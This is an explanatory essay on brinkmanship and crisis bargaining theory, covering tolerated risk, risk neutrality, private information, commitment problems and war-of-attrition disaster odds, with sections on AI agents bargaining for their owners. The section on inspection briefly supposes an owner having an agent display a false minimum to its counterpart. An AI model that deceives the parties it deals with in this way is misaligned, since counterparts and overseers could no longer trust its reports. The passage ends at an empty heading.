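# Brinkmanship and the risk of disaster that risk-neutral bargainers accept

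## How brinkmanship works and what risk neutrality means

Brinkmanship is a way of bargaining in which a side presses a demand by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The pressure lasts until one side gives way or the disaster happens. The disaster is the outcome that both sides rank last, such as a war between two nuclear powers that goes nuclear, a strike that bankrupts a firm bargaining with its union, or a crash between two drivers on a narrow road. The theory and much of its vocabulary developed during the Cold War, when American strategists wanted to know how two governments that could each destroy the other might still get their way in a dispute.

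### The threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Either can do the other far more harm than winning a dispute is worth, so a threat of nuclear attack would settle any dispute if the opponent believed it. But a state that carried out the threat would be destroyed in return, and its opponent knows this. Since both states are in this position, it is hard to see how either gains leverage. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this the credibility problem and asks why the two arsenals do not cancel each other out.

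The problem also arises with threats that don't involve nuclear weapons. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, presents it as a small game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways for the threatener to overcome this doubt: make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem irrational (or actually be irrational).

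A vaguer threat does not obviously help. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state that says it *may* attack admits it has kept the power to decide, and its opponent can guess what it will decide when the time comes. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed that the state keep the "may" but give up part of its control over the final decision. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. The state starts a process, such as a limited war or a blockade, that could lead to general war without anybody choosing it. A government that would never choose certain ruin might well accept a one-in-fifty chance of it, and its opponent can believe that it would take that risk.

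Schelling pictured two people roped together on a slope that curves down towards a chasm. The footing gets worse with every step down. A climber who moves lower may slip despite his best efforts, and if he does, the rope will pull his partner down too. Neither knows exactly how large the risk is. If the brink were instead the sharp edge of a cliff, a climber could stand there safely and threaten to jump, but his partner would have no reason to believe him.

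Brinkmanship depends on risk that rises gradually. In another of Schelling's cases, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at sixty, speeding up would give the driver no leverage. He needs speeds that carry some risk of death but not certain death. He also has to run that risk himself, from the moment he speeds up until the hitchhiker has understood and complied. Schelling imagined a purer version, a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a total war if a certain number comes up. Nobody can stop the box until the other side meets the demand. The daily probability can't be too high, or the box might go off before the other side had time to give in.

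In a real crisis, chance enters through false alarms, mechanical failures, panic and misread intentions. Schelling added that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders is an imperfect decision system. Its actions may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies the staff have finished, and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. The risk can therefore exist even if no one means to use it. A crisis that ends quietly may still have carried a large risk of disaster.

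In the brinkmanship model, every side would like the risk to be lower. Each holds out a little longer because it dislikes backing down even more than the risk, and because it hopes the other will find the situation too dangerous first. Statesmen's reluctance to run risks is therefore consistent with the model, though Powell complains that critics have often taken it as evidence against the model.

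### How much risk a side will tolerate

In the simplest models a crisis can end for each side in one of three ways: it prevails, it concedes, or disaster strikes both. Write u for the utility that a side attaches to each outcome. If it concedes, it gets u(concede) for certain. Suppose it could instead prevail by running a risk r of disaster, and suppose it knew this. Its expected utility from holding out would be

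(1 − r) × u(prevail) + r × u(disaster).

Holding out is worth it as long as this is at least u(concede). Solving for the largest r that passes the test gives the tolerated risk:

R = (u(prevail) − u(concede)) / (u(prevail) − u(disaster)).

R rises when prevailing becomes more valuable or conceding more painful, and falls when disaster becomes worse. Powell derives the same expression and calls it a state's resolve. He writes w for the payoff from prevailing, s for the cost of submitting and d for the cost of disaster, which gives R = (w + s)/(w + d). Since s and d are costs, the utilities of submitting and disaster are −s and −d, so the two formulas are identical.

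Tolerated risk is the most risk a side will accept, and a side will usually run much less. The derivation assumed that running the risk would be enough to win, but a real bargainer does not know when the other side will quit, so running a little more risk only somewhat improves its chance of winning. In one of Powell's numerical cases, a state with a tolerated risk of 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%.

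The calculation is older than nuclear weapons. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used a version of it in 1930 to analyse bargaining between unions and employers. Each side has a demand on the table, and each can accept the other's offer or insist on its own and risk a breakdown, meaning a failure to reach any agreement. For each side there is a probability of breakdown at which it would be indifferent between accepting and insisting. If breakdown has utility zero, that probability is

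(u(own demand) − u(other's offer)) / u(own demand),

which is the tolerated-risk formula with the other side's offer in the place of conceding. Zeuthen supposed that the side with the lower figure makes the next concession.

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, put this into modern utility terms. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, reports that Harsanyi showed it leads to the same settlement as the mathematician John Nash's theory, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains. Side 1 has the lower figure exactly when the product of the two sides' utilities is higher under side 2's proposal than under side 1's. So the side whose proposal has the smaller product gives ground, and this continues until no proposal has a larger product. But Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi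 Theory of Bargaining*, found that this result can be extremely sensitive to small departures from the assumption that both bargainers see the costs of disagreement identically.

The same quantity is implicit in Schelling's treatment of the hitchhiker. Let π be the probability that the threatener follows through if the other side refuses, and let aπ be the probability that disaster happens anyway, by accident, even if the other side complies. Schelling scaled the payoffs so that each side gains 1 from getting its way. Write X for what the threatened side would lose in a disaster and Y for what the threatener would lose. The threat is then both effective and worth making only if

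1/(1 + X) < π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

The term on the left is the risk the threatened side will tolerate. The inequality on the right requires aπ, the accidental part, to be below the risk the threatener will tolerate, 1/(1 + Y). If X and Y are both 9, each side tolerates a 10% risk. If a is one half, any π between 10% and 20% satisfies both inequalities. If a is 1, complying does nothing to reduce the danger, and no such threat is worth making.

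The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which considered a Soviet leadership that could either launch a nuclear attack or wait and risk the United States attacking first. Ellsberg defined the critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet side would be indifferent between striking and waiting. Ellsberg wanted American forces designed to raise this figure, so that only near-certainty of an American attack would provoke a Soviet strike. Brinkmanship uses the same indifference calculation, but there the gamble is holding out, so a high critical risk means that a side will accept a greater chance of disaster before backing down.

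It is convenient to compress the three payoffs into one number. The stakes ratio, θ, is the gain from prevailing over conceding divided by the loss from disaster compared with conceding:

θ = (u(prevail) − u(concede)) / (u(concede) − u(disaster)).

The denominator in the formula for R is the sum of that gain and that loss. Dividing top and bottom by the loss gives

R = θ/(1 + θ).

A side that stands to gain as much as it could lose has a stakes ratio θ of 1 and tolerates a 50% risk of disaster. If it stands to lose a hundred times what it could gain, θ is 0.01 and the risk it tolerates, R, is just under 1%. When θ is small, R is nearly equal to it.

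### Risk-neutral about what?

The formula uses utilities, which are hard to observe, but an outsider can often see a resource such as money, territory or market share. Suppose a side ends up with 0 units of the resource if disaster occurs, 1 if it concedes and 2 if it prevails. Calculated from these amounts, θ is 1.

A risk-neutral side values a gamble over the resource at its average payoff, so its utility is simply the number of units, and

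R = (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 50%.

A risk-averse side values the same gamble below its average. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of units, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Then

R = (√2 − 1)/√2 ≈ 29%.

If each side could win by running a 40% risk of disaster, the risk-neutral side would take the risk, because it would get 1.2 units on average, more than the 1 unit it would get by conceding. The risk-averse side would concede, because its average utility would be about 0.85 if it took the risk and 1 if it conceded.

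Any utility function that flattens as the resource grows lowers R, as the square root does. Each unit gained between conceding and prevailing adds less utility than each unit gained between disaster and conceding, which lowers θ in utility terms and therefore R. How far R falls depends on how sharply the function bends. A side with logarithmic utility would accept no risk of ending with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as the resource approaches zero.

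The risk a side tolerates also depends on what else it owns. If the square-root side has another 100 units that it would not lose in a disaster, the outcomes leave it with 100, 101 or 102, and the risk it tolerates rises to 49.9%, almost that of a risk-neutral side. Risk aversion of this kind makes a large difference only when disaster would take much of what a side has.

The term "risk-neutral" is therefore informative only if the resource is named. Ellsberg explains in a footnote that utilities of this kind represent a decision-maker's preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes. The theorist assigns the numbers so that the decision-maker's actual choices maximise expected utility. So everyone who maximises expected utility is risk-neutral about their own utility, however timid or bold they are about anything else. For example, the square-root bargainer is risk-averse about units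 of the resource but risk-neutral about the square root of the number of units.

Such utilities are measured on a scale where u(disaster) is 0 and u(prevail) is 1. On this scale, u(concede) is the chance of prevailing, with disaster as the alternative, that this side would find just as good as conceding. If that chance is 71%, u(concede) is 0.71 and the tolerated risk is the remaining 29%. The utility is thus inferred from the tolerated risk, so saying that a side accepts a high risk because of its utilities explains very little. By contrast, somebody could check the claim that the side values money linearly and that these sums are at stake.

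Schelling wrote that subjecting both sides to a 1% risk of enormous disaster each week is "somewhat similar" to inflicting steady weekly damage worth 1% of the disaster, and he asked readers to take those words flexibly. The two are exactly equivalent only for a side that is risk-neutral about damage. A risk-averse side would prefer the steady damage.

### Other reasons to accept more risk

Attitude to risk is only one of the things that affect R, and the others are easy to mistake for it. The table gives the tolerated risk for each of the two utility functions when the payoffs in the example change one at a time.

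| Case | Disaster | Concede | Prevail | R, risk-neutral | R, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 29% |
| Larger prize | 0 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 55% |
| More painful concession | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Milder disaster | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 59% |
| Prize arrives late, worth 1.5 today | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 18% |

High stakes can outweigh caution. The side with square-root utility and a prize of 5 will accept a greater risk of disaster than the risk-neutral side with a prize of 2, even though it is more cautious about every gamble over the resource. A state defending something it cannot bear to lose may look reckless for the same reason.

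Indifference to disaster also raises R. As the disaster payoff rises towards the payoff from conceding, R approaches 100% whatever the shape of the utility function. This could describe a leader who expects to lose office, or worse, by conceding, or a negotiator whose losses would fall on somebody else. Such a bargainer may be quite risk-averse about the resource and still accept a high risk of disaster.

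Patience can raise or lower the risk a side accepts. If holding out delays the prize, a patient side discounts the prize less and tolerates more risk, as the first and last rows show. If the prize comes at once and the damage from a disaster would build up over years, the impatient side tolerates more risk. Willingness to wait also differs from willingness to gamble, though both make a side hold out longer.

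The risk a side is prepared to run does not by itself reveal its attitude to risk. An observer who knew only that a side would run a 50% risk could not tell whether it was the risk-neutral bargainer in the first row or the square-root bargainer in the third. The observer would also need to know the payoffs, which in a real crisis are mostly guesswork.

### From one side to two

So far each side has faced a fixed gamble, but in a crisis the gamble depends on what the other side does. The simplest model of this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. Each driver should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The game has two stable outcomes, in each of which exactly one side yields, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

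Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver randomises between swerving and holding course, so occasionally neither swerves. Each driver's odds must leave the other indifferent between the two choices, so they depend on the other driver's payoffs and not on his own.

The war of attrition is Chicken played over time. Each side chooses how long to hold out, and in a brinkmanship crisis the chance of disaster grows as long as both stay in. Powell compares this to an unusual auction in which each side bids the amount of risk it will accept. The higher bidder wins, but both sides bear the risk set by the lower bid, because both are exposed to the danger until the loser quits.

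How long a side should stay in depends on what each side knows. Private information means facts about a side's own payoffs or tolerated risk that the other side cannot observe. In Powell's model, if both sides knew which of them had the higher tolerated risk, the side with the lower tolerated risk would give way at the outset and neither would run any risk.

These definitions raise the question of whether two AI agents bargaining with each other on behalf of people, firms or governments would end in disaster more often than the people they replace. Suppose the agents are risk-neutral about money, or whatever other resource is at stake, and the people are risk-averse about it. With the same payoffs, each agent would tolerate a greater risk of disaster than the person it replaced. But each would also face an opponent equally willing to risk disaster, and would have to take that into account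 in deciding how long to hold out.

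## Why bargaining breaks down when each side's tolerance for risk is private

Powell concluded that a brinkmanship crisis cannot start if both sides know which of them tolerates more risk. Suppose one state tolerates a 30% risk of nuclear war, the other tolerates 10%, and both know this. The bolder state is willing to let the risk go past 10%, and by then the more cautious state would rather concede. The cautious state therefore cannot win, and backing down later would only mean running some risk for nothing. It backs down immediately, so the crisis never starts.

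A crisis occurs only if the states are unsure which of them is bolder. Each may then think that it is probably the bolder one and hold out, hoping the other will quit. As time passes and neither quits, each learns that the other is bolder than it had thought. Unless disaster happens first, one eventually decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies the risk, and quits.

### How uncertainty turns into risk

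When neither state knows how much risk the other will tolerate, each state in Powell's model quits at the point where the extra danger of going further outweighs the extra chance of winning. That point depends on how much risk the state itself will tolerate and on what each side believes about the other. A state holds out longer if its opponent thinks it is tough, and gives up sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough.

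Powell traced how the risk of disaster changes as one state revises its opinion of the other. If the state is nearly sure that its opponent is timid, there is little doubt about who will win, and the two run little risk. As it comes to see its opponent as tougher, the contest looks closer and the risk rises. Once it is nearly sure that its opponent is the bolder side, the risk falls again. Powell also cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that if crises become dangerous more quickly, both sides quit sooner and run the same risk overall.

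The side that tolerates less risk can sometimes win, because its opponent may quit first if it wrongly believes that side has a high tolerance for risk.

*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) models a crisis between two states capable of destroying each other. The states move in sequence with incomplete information, which gave the idea of critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988), each state is uncertain about the other's resolve, and the more resolute state may lose. Greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail or lower its expected payoff, and reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis. In Powell's 2003 model, however, a more resolute state always holds out longer, other things being equal. How much a high tolerance for risk helps depends partly on how the theorist sets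 up the moves.

Uncertainty matters in other games too. *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'* analyzes one in which a challenger may contest the status quo and a defender must either capitulate or escalate. War can be a rational outcome of this game when each player is unsure whether the other would rather concede or fight, but it cannot be one in two-stage games with complete information.

Another limitation of standard brinkmanship models is that military strength plays almost no part in them. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, attributes this largely to the modellers' assumptions. When Powell let the challenger choose how much force to use, the challenger used less force when the defender was more likely to be the more resolute side.

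### One offer and an unknown minimum

The same trade-off appears in a single round of bargaining over money. A proposer offers the responder an amount x out of a total of 1, and keeps 1 − x if the responder accepts. The responder accepts any offer at least as high as what it would get without a deal, and only the responder knows this minimum. As far as the proposer can tell, the minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that the responder accepts an offer of x is x. If the responder refuses, the proposer gets nothing.

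A risk-neutral proposer maximises its average money, which is

x(1 − x).

The derivative, 1 − 2x, is zero at x = 1/2, so the proposer offers half. The responder refuses half the time, and the proposer earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 on average.

A proposer with square-root utility instead maximises

x√(1 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. The chance of breakdown falls to 1/3, and the proposer earns 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. The proposer gives up about 11% of its average income and avoids a third of the breakdowns.

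If the proposer's utility is money raised to the power a, the same calculation gives an offer of 1/(1 + a) and a breakdown risk of a/(1 + a). A risk-seeking proposer, one that values a gamble above its average payoff, has a > 1, and with a = 2 it offers only 1/3.

| Proposer | Offer | Breakdown risk | Proposer's average money | Responder's average gain over its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (square root) | 2/3 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
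| Risk-neutral | 1/2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Risk-seeking (square) | 1/3 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Any, if it knows the minimum | The minimum | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

Nobody in this example makes a mistake. The proposer could prevent breakdown by offering everything, but then it would keep nothing. If it knew the minimum the other side would accept, it would offer exactly that and never lose a deal. Private information therefore causes all the breakdowns here, and the proposer's attitude to risk determines how many there are.

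In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found the same pattern in a model where one state seizes disputed territory and the other either accepts the loss or fights. If the first state knows how costly the second would find a war, it takes just as much as the second will tolerate, and there is no war. If it doesn't know, taking more gives it a better result if the second state accepts, but also makes a fight more likely. Fearon proved that under broad conditions, the first state's best choice carries some risk of war if its own war costs are not too large, even when the two states agree completely about who would win.

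### Why a side cannot just announce its limit

A responder can't prevent breakdown by telling the proposer its minimum, because the proposer has no reason to believe it. If the proposer believed such statements and raised its offer to match, a responder with a minimum of 0.2 would do better to claim 0.7, and so would every other responder with a low minimum.

Fearon made this argument precise with a model in which the threatened state can say anything before the aggressor acts. If some statement led the aggressor to seize less, the threatened state would make it however willing it really was to fight. The aggressor therefore learns nothing useful, and in any equilibrium where it does not randomise its demand, it makes the same demand whatever the threatened state says. The risk of war is then the same as it would be without any statement.

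Fearon's main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also suspected that Britain and France might promise to support Russia merely to avoid alienating it. Bethmann Hollweg himself concealed the extent of Germany's support for Austria's plans, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Britain gave its stronger warning only on 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for Austria and Germany.

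A message is informative only if a less resolute state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can pass this test if it creates a real danger of war, since a state that is willing to fight has less to fear from that danger. Fearon concluded that a rational state may run a risk of war to prove that it would fight. Brinkmanship thus conveys information that words cannot, but such signals can make war more likely overall.

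Giving way also reveals information, which matters if the same sides will bargain again. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, studied a proposer who makes a new offer each period, indefinitely, to someone who can veto it. A veto leaves both with nothing for that period. In one kind of equilibrium, which Hwang attributes to the proposer's love of risk, the proposer opens with a low offer that only the weakest type of vetoer would accept. A vetoer who accepts it reveals her weakness, and from then on the proposer offers exactly her minimum, leaving her no gain. If she had refused, she might have received a much better offer. So she will accept the first offer only if it makes up for all the worse ones to come, and the proposer finds it hard to offer that much. Hwang gives this as the reason brinkmanship so often fails. In the equilibria that Hwang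 attributes to risk aversion, the proposer does not attempt it.

The vetoer can defend herself with a precondition, as a union might by refusing to start talks until the employer promises not to cut wages. In Hwang's extended model, the vetoer sets a threshold and automatically rejects any lower offer without seeing it. If the proposer is likely enough to meet the threshold, the vetoer can gain by setting a favourable one and keeping to it. The model suits strikes and government shutdowns better than nuclear crises, because in its "disaster" the two sides lose only one period's gains and can bargain again in the next.

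### Is private information the only cause?

Private information does not always lead to breakdown. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, considered a mediator who proposes a division to two states, each with private information about how well it would do in a war. If the settlement must never lead to war, the mediator can't punish a leader who exaggerates, so a weak leader can always claim to be strong. Each side must therefore get at least what the strongest version of that side would expect from war. Peace is possible if the prize is large enough to give both sides that much.

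The one-offer example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the responder's minimum is at most 0.8. A risk-neutral proposer still does best by offering half, which the responder refuses 37.5% of the time, even though an offer of 0.8 would always succeed and leave the proposer 0.2. If the minimum is at most 0.4, the proposer offers 0.4 and the responder always accepts. The proposer still doesn't know the exact minimum, but a lower offer is no longer worth the risk of refusal.

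Bargaining can also break down without private information. Powell's argument about known tolerances requires one side to be recognisably more cautious, so it does not cover two sides with identical payoffs. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, disaster is worth 0 to each driver, swerving is worth 1 whatever the other driver does, and prevailing is worth 2. If one driver holds course with probability one half, the other gets 1 on average from either choice. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers therefore hold course half the time. They crash a quarter of the time, even though each knows all the payoffs and is unsure only of what the other will do.

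A second exception arises when the sides cannot commit to an agreement. Fearon's most important case is a state whose power is growing. Suppose two states divide 1 unit in every period, and each values a unit next period at 90% of a unit now, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning a war now, but a 70% chance from the next period on. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting.

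If the declining state fights now, it expects 80% of 10, minus 1, which is 7. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the 1 unit available today. From the next period on, the declining state could expect only 2 from a war, so the rising state will leave it just 0.2 units per period, a stream also worth 2. That stream is worth 1.8 today, so waiting is worth at most 2.8. Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave the declining state 0.75 units per period, but the rising state would have an incentive to abandon that division once it became strong, so the declining state attacks. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, applied this reasoning to trade wars between fully informed states. In their model, a rising state may keep trade barriers in place because a smaller market is less worth fighting over.

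A large advantage from striking first can cause a similar problem. Suppose a state would win 80% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if its opponent did, and each side's losses from war would equal a tenth of the prize's value. The state needs at least 70% of the prize to refrain from attacking, but its opponent will attack rather than let it keep more than 50%. Any peaceful division would leave at least one of them wanting to attack. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, because European powers had lived at peace with the same technology before July 1914. He thought it more often narrows the range of possible agreements and makes other problems harder to solve.

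*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) also studies sides that cannot commit. In its model, a potential aggressor demands payments from a weaker country. A single large payment buys little security, because the aggressor can take it and then ask for more. A steady stream works better, because the aggressor would lose the remaining payments by attacking. In the model, risk-neutral sides can keep the peace this way even if the payments make the aggressor stronger. Risk-averse sides may be unable to, because each concession increases the losses the weaker side expects in future, so risk aversion does not make peace easier in every model.

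Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier had found that a blackmailer gets nothing if carrying out the threat would also hurt the blackmailer. Schwarz and Sonin then replaced the all-or-nothing threat with a series of small ones, each a visible action with only a small chance of starting a war, such as firing over the victim's head. If no war follows, the victim has seen that the aggressor will act, and the aggressor can repeat the action. There may then be an equilibrium in which the aggressor extracts everything the victim would pay to avoid war. Schwarz and Sonin compare this to a manager who can impose small penalties and so gets more effort from a worker than one who can only fire him. The manager may never need to impose the penalties, so greater bargaining power of this kind does not necessarily mean more breakdowns.

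Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon accepted that this could cause war in principle but doubted that it often does, because the two sides can pay one another, link the dispute to another issue, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Alternating kings would have been unworkable in nineteenth-century Spain, but Fearon attributed this to domestic politics and convention. A lottery also requires the loser to accept the result, which is again a problem of commitment.

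Finally, risk-seeking sides may find no division acceptable. Suppose each of two states has an even chance of winning the whole prize in a war, and the war costs each of them 0.1 in utility. War is worth 0.4 to each. Risk-neutral states would accept any share of at least 0.4, so they can agree on any split from 40–60 to 60–40. With square-root utility, a share of 0.16 is enough, and the range is much wider. But if utility is the square of the share, each state needs about 0.63, which they cannot both have. Even these states would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to war, since the toss is worth 0.5 to each, if they could trust the loser to honor the result. Fearon thought that few leaders were this risk-seeking, with Hitler as a possible exception.

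### If AI agents could inspect each other

Two AI agents might be able to show each other their instructions and payoffs in a way that two governments cannot. Fearon's reasoning about states suggests that if both sides could share their private information and believe what they learned, they could find the agreements that both prefer to a fight. In the one-offer example, the combined average gain would then rise from 0.375 with a risk-neutral proposer to 0.5.

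Inspection would hurt the responder, however. A proposer that could read the responder's minimum would offer exactly that, and the responder's average gain would fall from 0.125 to zero. The responder's owner would therefore have good reason to block inspection or have the agent display a false minimum. Hwang's vetoer has a similar fear, and refuses tolerable offers to avoid revealing that she is weak. Inspection would help only if the agents could not fake what they showed and the side with less bargaining power got something in return for allowing inspection.

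Disclosing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the 1904 war with Japan, Russia underestimated the Japanese army and refused to compromise. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the mistake, partly because Russia would not have believed an announcement, and partly because revealing how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. An agent whose leverage depends on surprise would face the same difficulty. Incomplete inspection carries a different danger, since Powell's 1988 result implies that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. For instance, an agent that wrongly thinks it is outmatched might concede at once, but hold out if it learns that the contest is close.

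Even perfect inspection would not solve the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approached artificial superintelligence, and that commitment problems would contribute most. The essay is about rivalry between states, but the distinction between the two causes also applies to agents. Even if one agent can read another's current instructions, the other's owner could change them after the agreement.

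Two copies of the same model with the same instructions might also inspect each other and find that they tolerate exactly the same risk. In Powell's argument, the more cautious side gives way, but here neither side would be more cautious. They would be playing Chicken with known payoffs, and they could still crash unless they had an agreed way to choose which of them yields.

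## How much disaster risk two equal bargainers run

The war of attrition can be used to calculate the risk of disaster between two equal sides, whether copies of one AI model or governments with the same stakes and the same attitude to risk. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, studied a continuous version of brinkmanship. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, use the same payoffs to calculate how often the sides reach disaster before one concedes.

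### Two sides with the same known stakes

The confrontation starts at level 0 and escalates until one side concedes or the level reaches a threshold that triggers disaster. The threshold is random, and neither side knows it. The levels could be days of a strike or degrees of military alert. A side that concedes in time gets 1, and the other gets 1 + θ. If disaster comes first, both get 0. With these payoffs, θ is the stakes ratio. Sorokin and Winter assume both sides are risk-neutral.

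Suppose that both sides have the same θ and know it. At every level, each side has to decide whether to hold out a little longer. Doing so adds a small chance h of disaster, which would cost the side the 1 it could have had by conceding. There is also a small chance c that the rival concedes in the meantime, which would give the side an extra θ. The side is indifferent when

θ × c = h.

If the rival were more likely to concede than this, holding out would be the better choice. If the rival were less likely to concede, the side should quit. In the mixed equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at 1/θ times the rate at which disaster threatens. When θ is 1, three things are equally likely to happen next: one side concedes, the other concedes, or disaster strikes. The chance of disaster is one third. For other values of θ it is

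1/(1 + 2/θ) = θ/(2 + θ).

If two bargainers each tolerate a risk R, the chance of disaster is R/(2 − R), which is about half of R when R is small. A pair that tolerates 10% runs a 5.3% risk of disaster, and a pair that tolerates 50% runs a 33% risk. In the single round of Chicken with the same payoffs, two drivers who tolerated 50% crashed 25% of the time, so playing the game over time is somewhat more dangerous with these payoffs.

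Neither side gains from this contest on average, because the expected loss from disaster cancels the expected gain from winning the prize. Each side is always indifferent between holding out and conceding, so its expected payoff is 1, the same as it would get by conceding at the start.

### Why this equilibrium and not another

The game has other equilibria, some of which carry no risk. If one side is certain to hold out forever, the other should concede immediately, so the first side never has to carry out its threat and runs no risk by making it. The 33% figure depends on a reason to exclude such equilibria.

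Sorokin and Winter use a standard method to select an equilibrium. They suppose that each side has a small chance of being a "wild type" that never concedes. An ordinary type that refuses to concede now risks disaster, because its rival may be equally stubborn. If a rival is still there at the level by which every ordinary rival would have conceded, it must be a wild type, and going further would add danger without any chance of winning. Ordinary types on both sides must therefore stop at the same highest level. Only one equilibrium meets this condition, and if the two sides are alike in advance, they use the same strategy in it. Sorokin and Winter then let the chance of a wild type shrink to zero and keep the equilibrium that results.

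*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) explains why the method works. An uncompromising type gives each player an unavoidable loss that depends on how long that player plans to fight. This guarantees a unique equilibrium with two players but not with more, so the figures here do not apply directly to a crisis with three sides.

The formula also applies only to sides that have no agreed tie-break, such as a coin toss that both would honor.

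### When each side knows only its own stakes

In the fuller model, each side knows its own θ but only the probabilities of its rival's possible values. Sides with higher stakes hold out longer, so as the crisis goes on, each side can rule out the values at which its rival would already have conceded. The extra danger a side accepts at each moment must equal its θ multiplied by the chance that its rival concedes in that moment.

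Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving the condition shows that a side with stakes θ plans to hold out until the accumulated chance of disaster reaches

1 − (1 − θ)e^θ,

where e is about 2.718. This is 18% for a side with θ of 0.5 and 75% for a side with θ of 0.9. The 75% may look irrational, because a side with stakes of 0.9 tolerates a risk of only 47% even when running it is sure to win. But the side will go that far only if its rival is still holding out, and nine times out of ten the rival would have conceded earlier. By the time it gets there, the danger it has already survived is no longer a cost. Averaged over all the rivals it might meet, its chance of disaster is about 27%.

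Sorokin and Winter calculate that a crisis between two such sides ends peacefully with probability 4e − 10, or about 87%. The remaining 13% risk of disaster is lower than the 20% that two sides would face if both had θ of exactly 0.5 and knew it. Each side also does better on average, with an expected payoff of 1.15 instead of 1.

This is consistent with the argument that private information causes crises, because that argument compares uncertain sides with sides that can see which of them is more cautious. Here the uncertain sides are compared with sides that know they are equal, so their knowledge gives neither a reason to quit first. Under uncertainty the two sides can differ, and the one with the lower stakes gives way before the danger has grown very large. Sorokin and Winter find that, among all symmetric cases with the same average θ, disaster is most likely when both sides have exactly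 that average.

### Higher stakes, and better knowledge of them

Raising the stakes makes disaster more likely. With known stakes, this follows because θ/(2 + θ) rises with θ. For private stakes, Sorokin and Winter prove that the chance of peace cannot rise if every percentile of the distribution of θ rises or stays the same.

A more valuable prize can even leave both sides worse off. In Sorokin and Winter's example, θ still lies between 0 and 1, but high values become more common, so its average rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of peace falls from 87% to 81%, and each side's expected payoff falls from 1.15 to 1.12. The winner gets more, but both sides compete harder for the prize, and the extra danger lowers their expected payoffs by more than the better prize raises them.

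The paper's main result concerns how well each side knows its own stakes. A government may not know how much a strait or a province would be worth to it after the costs of taking and holding it. If the true benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, a risk-neutral side with no further information acts on the average, which is half the maximum. Sorokin and Winter compare this with a case where each side learns its own true benefit but not its rival's.

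| Largest possible benefit | Average benefit | Chance of disaster, neither side informed | Chance of disaster, each side knows its own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 21% |
| 10 | 5 | 71% | 47% |

A side concedes sooner if it learns that its benefit is small and holds out longer if it learns that its benefit is large. The danger that each side plans to accept stays the same on average. But the crisis ends as soon as either side concedes, so one side with low stakes is enough to end it early. Better information therefore lowers the average danger accumulated by the time of the first planned concession.

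The proof requires the two sides' benefits to be independent, so it does not cover uncertainty about something that matters to both, such as how much oil lies under a disputed field. It also compares sides that already have their information when the crisis begins. If they expected a better estimate later, they might hold out until they had it.

If only one of two equal sides learns a little more about its benefit, the chance of peace still rises, but by half as much as if both had learned more. If the sides are unequal, a little more information for one of them can make disaster more likely.

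### Why more dangerous steps may not mean more disasters

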